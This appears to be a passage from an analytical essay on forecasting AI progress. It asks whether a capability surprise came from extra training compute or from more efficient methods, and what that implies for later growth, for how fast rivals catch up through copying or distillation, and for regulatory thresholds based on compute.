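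Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop in which capability raises revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute raises capability. They add that money from investors, based on their expectations, funds much more of the leading companies' budgets than current revenue does. A surprisingly good model may therefore increase later spending even if it was good only because its developer had spent more than expected. In the example, that would put the forecast closer to 191 than to 183, or above 191.

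Spending still has limits, and the industry as a whole is closer to them than any single training run is. In 2018 OpenAI argued that absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. By 2026, capital spending on AI alone was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on track to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in. After that point, they need to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors.

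The supply of computation is also growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Spending is growing faster, at fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This is possible partly because the companies can take a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew fourfold a year while capacity grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter of the total to all of it in about three years.

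Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth in compute. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its results. Investors want to see those results before they pay for the next increase. On this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, whereas its earlier growth implied around 2030. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if companies gave training a larger share of their chips.

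The first premise would be exactly right if there were a fixed ceiling on compute. Suppose that no developer in the example can afford more than 10^27.3 FLOP, the amount the forecaster had expected in two years. A developer that has already used 10^26.8 FLOP would reach the ceiling in about nine months. The forecast for one year later would rise from 171.5 to 178, but the forecast for two years later would stay at 183.

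#### Why the compute was higher

The reason for the extra compute is a better guide to whether the increase will last than the amount is. A company that has built a new data centre will still have it when it trains the next model, but a company that gave training a larger share of its existing chips can repeat the increase only until it runs out of chips to reassign. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so OpenAI may still have many chips it could reassign, but it would have to give up experiments to do so.

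Longer training runs have a limit too. Epoch AI finds that they have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and that developers will reach this length around 2027 on current trends. A developer that surprised forecasters by training for eight months could train for that long again, but it could hardly double the length.

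Even a very large increase in compute may not last. A forecaster who had assumed that later models would use at least as much compute as GPT-4.5 would probably have overestimated GPT-5's compute.

### Whether efficiency gains last

The best reason to expect efficiency gains to persist is that a developer has to pay for compute again with every model but can reuse a method. But an analyst observes only the remainder, and part of it may not recur. In the earlier version of the example that included testing error, only 6.4 of the 10 points in the remainder came from efficiency, so the forecaster should carry forward at most 6.4 points.

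Even the 6.4 points may be partly specific to one model, since efficiency varies widely between models from the same developer. Two or three efficient releases in a row are much stronger evidence of better methods than a single one.

#### A lasting gain without lasting growth

A real improvement can also be permanent without recurring. Cunningham and colleagues show how progress on one part of training can produce a short "growth spurt" that ends when another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose that training has two necessary stages, each using half of the compute. If a developer makes one stage ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55 per cent of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold, and any further progress would have to come from the other stage.

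They suggest that better filtering of pre-training text was probably a one-time gain. Developers may find it easier to keep adding data for later stages of training, such as tasks for reinforcement learning. In the example, a one-time gain supports a forecast of 191. Reaching 201 requires efficiency to grow twice as fast for two more years, and a single release is weak evidence that it will.

Much of the past gain in efficiency seems to have depended on growing compute, which further complicates the forecast. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their compute was growing. They had no reason to look for methods that needed more compute than they could get, and no way to test them. If compute became scarce, they might put more effort into methods that work well in small training runs, as academic researchers already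 do. The past link between efficiency and scale may therefore exaggerate how much efficiency growth would slow.

Secrecy affects the third part of the premise, that gains spread to rivals. It makes little difference to a forecast of the same developer's next model, since the developer still has the method, but it matters a great deal for forecasts about other developers.

### Whether the two are independent

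Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute. A company with more chips can test more ideas, and at a scale closer to that of its largest models. This is the main objection to treating compute and efficiency as independent, which lets a forecaster revise one forecast and leave the other alone.

This makes little difference when dividing a single forecast error. In the example, compute's share of the 8-point surprise was 36 per cent. If the forecaster had expected compute and efficiency to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5, the share would have been 41 per cent. The effect on later growth could be much larger.

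Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen to progress if compute growth slowed and experiments were the only source of better methods. They forecast time horizons, a measure developed by METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. Their model makes the time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by efficiency. It then adds a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Writing X for the compute used in experiments and E for efficiency,

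growth rate of E ∝ X^λ / E^φ

Here λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up research, and φ measures how much harder further improvements become as methods get better. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which requires

growth rate of E = (λ/φ) × growth rate of X

An estimate based on OpenAI puts λ/φ at about 0.95, so efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the company's research compute, halving the growth rate of that compute also halves the growth rate of efficiency, and time horizons grow half as fast. A forecaster who held efficiency growth fixed would expect a slowdown of only about 26 per cent.

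The result changes little if human researchers contribute too. When Whitfill and colleagues gave labour about two thirds of the weight in research and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in 2025. In these, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. If the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

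These dates depend heavily on the assumed relationship between compute and time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on only two families of models and found some sign that returns fell at the largest scale. Allowing for this made the delays longer. A one-week time horizon at 50 per cent reliability came seven years late, rather than two years late as in the main version.

A more basic difficulty is that compute and efficiency both grew steadily over the years in the data, so the same record would appear if better methods had come mainly from something else that was growing, such as the number of researchers. The two-thirds weight on labour addresses part of this objection, but it rests on an estimate for one company. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption is contestable and that it rules out rapid progress from software alone. By contrast, Forethought's *Will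 Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance AI systems could greatly speed up AI research without additional hardware. Neither side yet has a direct test, such as a comparison of research teams that received different amounts of compute by chance.

Automated research may still depend on compute, because the AI systems doing it run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

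The forecast in the example depends on the third premise. Suppose the developer keeps its 8-point gain but compute growth halves to 0.325 orders of magnitude a year. If efficiency still grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the score two years later is 184.5. If efficiency growth also halves, the score is 179.5, which is below the original forecast of 183 despite the 8-point gain.

Efficiency gains can also increase investment in compute. An efficient model is cheaper to develop, and if it sells well, the revenue can pay for more compute. A forecaster who records an efficiency surprise but leaves the compute forecast unchanged may therefore be too cautious. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares after R1's release seem to have expected efficiency to reduce spending on compute, but that spending has kept growing.

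### When known results turn out to have used more compute

A forecaster may be surprised by a better score than expected, or by learning that a known result took more compute than anyone had thought. Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* considers the second kind of surprise, which includes OpenAI's 2018 figures. Those figures revealed nothing new about how strong AlphaGo Zero was, but many people took them as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used them to argue that human-level AI in the near term was plausible.

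Garfinkel argued that the same figures were at least as good a reason for pessimism. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, they had overestimated how much capability each increase in compute produced and how long the growth could last. If compute was a main driver of progress, they should expect a slowdown fairly soon, and expect to be disappointed by how far AI had come by then. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually take rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign.

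Suppose the best models gained 30 points on an index over three years, all from increased compute. Analysts thought compute had grown 100-fold in that time, but then learn that it grew 1,000-fold. Each tenfold increase was therefore worth 10 points, not 15. If developers can afford only two more tenfold increases, the forecast for the remaining gain falls from 30 points to 20. At the faster rate of growth, developers will also reach that limit in two years instead of three.

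The forecast doesn't change while compute keeps growing at its newly discovered rate, because three orders of magnitude every three years still produce 10 points a year. Garfinkel's argument matters when that growth ends, so it is also an argument about persistence, and how much it matters depends on how near the limit is. Compute growth slowed after 2018, much earlier than his readers would have expected from the OpenAI trend, but progress did not end in disappointment, partly because methods improved and spending later rose far above earlier levels.

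The same reasoning applies whenever a developer discloses its compute after a release. In the main example, the two-year forecast was about 188 while compute was undisclosed, assuming that only efficiency gains last. If the developer then announces that it used 10^26.8 FLOP, the efficiency surprise disappears and the forecast falls to 183. If it announces 10^25.8 FLOP, the forecast rises to 193. Disclosure of the larger run therefore lowers the long-range forecast, although journalists might report it as evidence of acceleration.

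One reply is that the estimate of capability may need revising, rather than the return on compute. If a system used far more compute than people thought, perhaps it was also more capable than their tests showed. This reply had some force in 2018, when researchers had no common scale for comparing a Go program with an image classifier and could easily disagree about how impressive either was. The reply is weaker when a capability index is available, because many models have been scored on the same tests. Benchmarks can still miss important abilities, but if that is the explanation, the model should do better than its index score predicts on new tests that its developer didn't prepare for. Without such evidence, it is more natural to lower the estimated return on compute.

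#### The exception for compute thresholds

In a footnote, Garfinkel describes a case in which the optimistic reading would be right. Suppose there is an amount of compute that is nearly enough to produce a system with the abilities of a human brain. If researchers can estimate that amount without relying on past returns to compute, and if spending will reach it before growth stops, then faster compute growth brings the date forward. For example, the threshold might be five years away instead of ten. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to argue convincingly that all these conditions hold. Even if they did, he thought the data should mainly change expectations of when such a system would arrive, not whether it would arrive in the near term at all.

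Carey's calculations show how hard the first condition is to meet. For one of his milestones, the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, he used estimates ranging from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaFLOPS-days, a span of more than eleven orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest estimate. The median is about 7 million petaFLOPS-days (roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP), and Carey expected the trend to pass it within 3.5 years.

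Grok 4 came close to that median in 2025, after about seven years. Its performance doesn't suggest that this amount of compute is special, since GPT-5 performed similarly with much less, by the estimates cited earlier. The comparison shows that a compute total means little without an estimate of efficiency. It doesn't refute Carey, because his milestone assumed a learning method as efficient as the brain's.

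### Who can build a similar model soon

The source of the surprise, compute or efficiency, matters more for forecasting how soon others can match the model. In the example, reaching a score of 168 with the expected methods takes 10^26.8 FLOP, which costs about $630 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If the developer instead reached 168 with 10^25.8 FLOP and better methods, a rival that learned those methods could match it for about $63 million.

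A rival that did not learn the leader's methods would be no better off than before. With 10^25.8 FLOP and ordinary methods, it would need a tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes two years at the usual rate. It would wait just as long if the leader's advantage came from compute. If the rival's compute also grows at the usual rate, the wait is about ten months in both cases. A leader's efficiency gain therefore lets rivals match its capability sooner only to the extent that they can copy the gain.

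Some innovations do spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade competitors to work on it.

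Copying also takes time and experimentation. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and it would also have to find out which details matter. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy finished methods from others. Large companies can also copy small ones, especially small companies that release their models openly, so copying does not reliably make up for a gap in compute.

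Distillation complicates the usual argument in a different way, because it can spread capability that came from compute. A rival that trains on a leading model's answers benefits from the leader's training run without paying for a similar one. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the number typically used in pre-training.

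Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so companies of their size would still be behind even with distillation. A leading company can also prevent much of the distillation by keeping its best model private or limiting who can use it.

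Measured delays are consistent with followers catching up fairly quickly but not completely. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag reflects the combined effects of copying, distillation, independent research and larger training runs, so it cannot show how quickly any one efficiency gain spread.

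After an efficiency surprise, forecasters should shorten the expected delay before rivals catch up. The reduction should be largest when the method is public or easy to guess and works in small training runs, and smallest when the gain depends on private data or on a scale that rivals cannot afford. After a compute surprise, the forecast depends mainly on whether rivals can use the model's outputs. If they can't, only those with similar budgets will match the model soon.

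### What it means for rules based on compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. In one version of the example, the model is trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which exceeds both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. In the other, the model reaches the same score with 10^25.8 FLOP, which exceeds only the EU's. An efficiency surprise, unlike a compute surprise of the same size, can therefore put a model of a given capability below a law's threshold.

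Over time, the two kinds of progress move a sensible threshold in opposite directions. Suppose a regulator starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to keep covering every model at least as capable as one trained with that amount today. At the example's rate of efficiency growth, it has to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ after two years, or to 10²⁴ if efficiency growth doubles. If it wants to cover only the few largest models of each year, it has to raise the threshold to 10^27.3 over the same period, so a single threshold can't meet both goals.

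Leaving a compute threshold unchanged also causes problems. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make a threshold at that level difficult to use. Many of those models would be far behind the frontier by then, and more efficient models below the threshold could be as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2025.

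A regulator should therefore respond differently depending on which change it expects to last. A one-off larger run is no reason to raise a threshold. A lasting efficiency gain that others can copy is a reason to add tests of capability, because many more developers will soon be able to build models this capable while staying below the compute threshold. Regulators may also get less warning of an efficiency gain, since a better method may be invisible from outside until the developer tests or releases the model, whereas a jump in compute often requires a data centre that takes a year or more to build.
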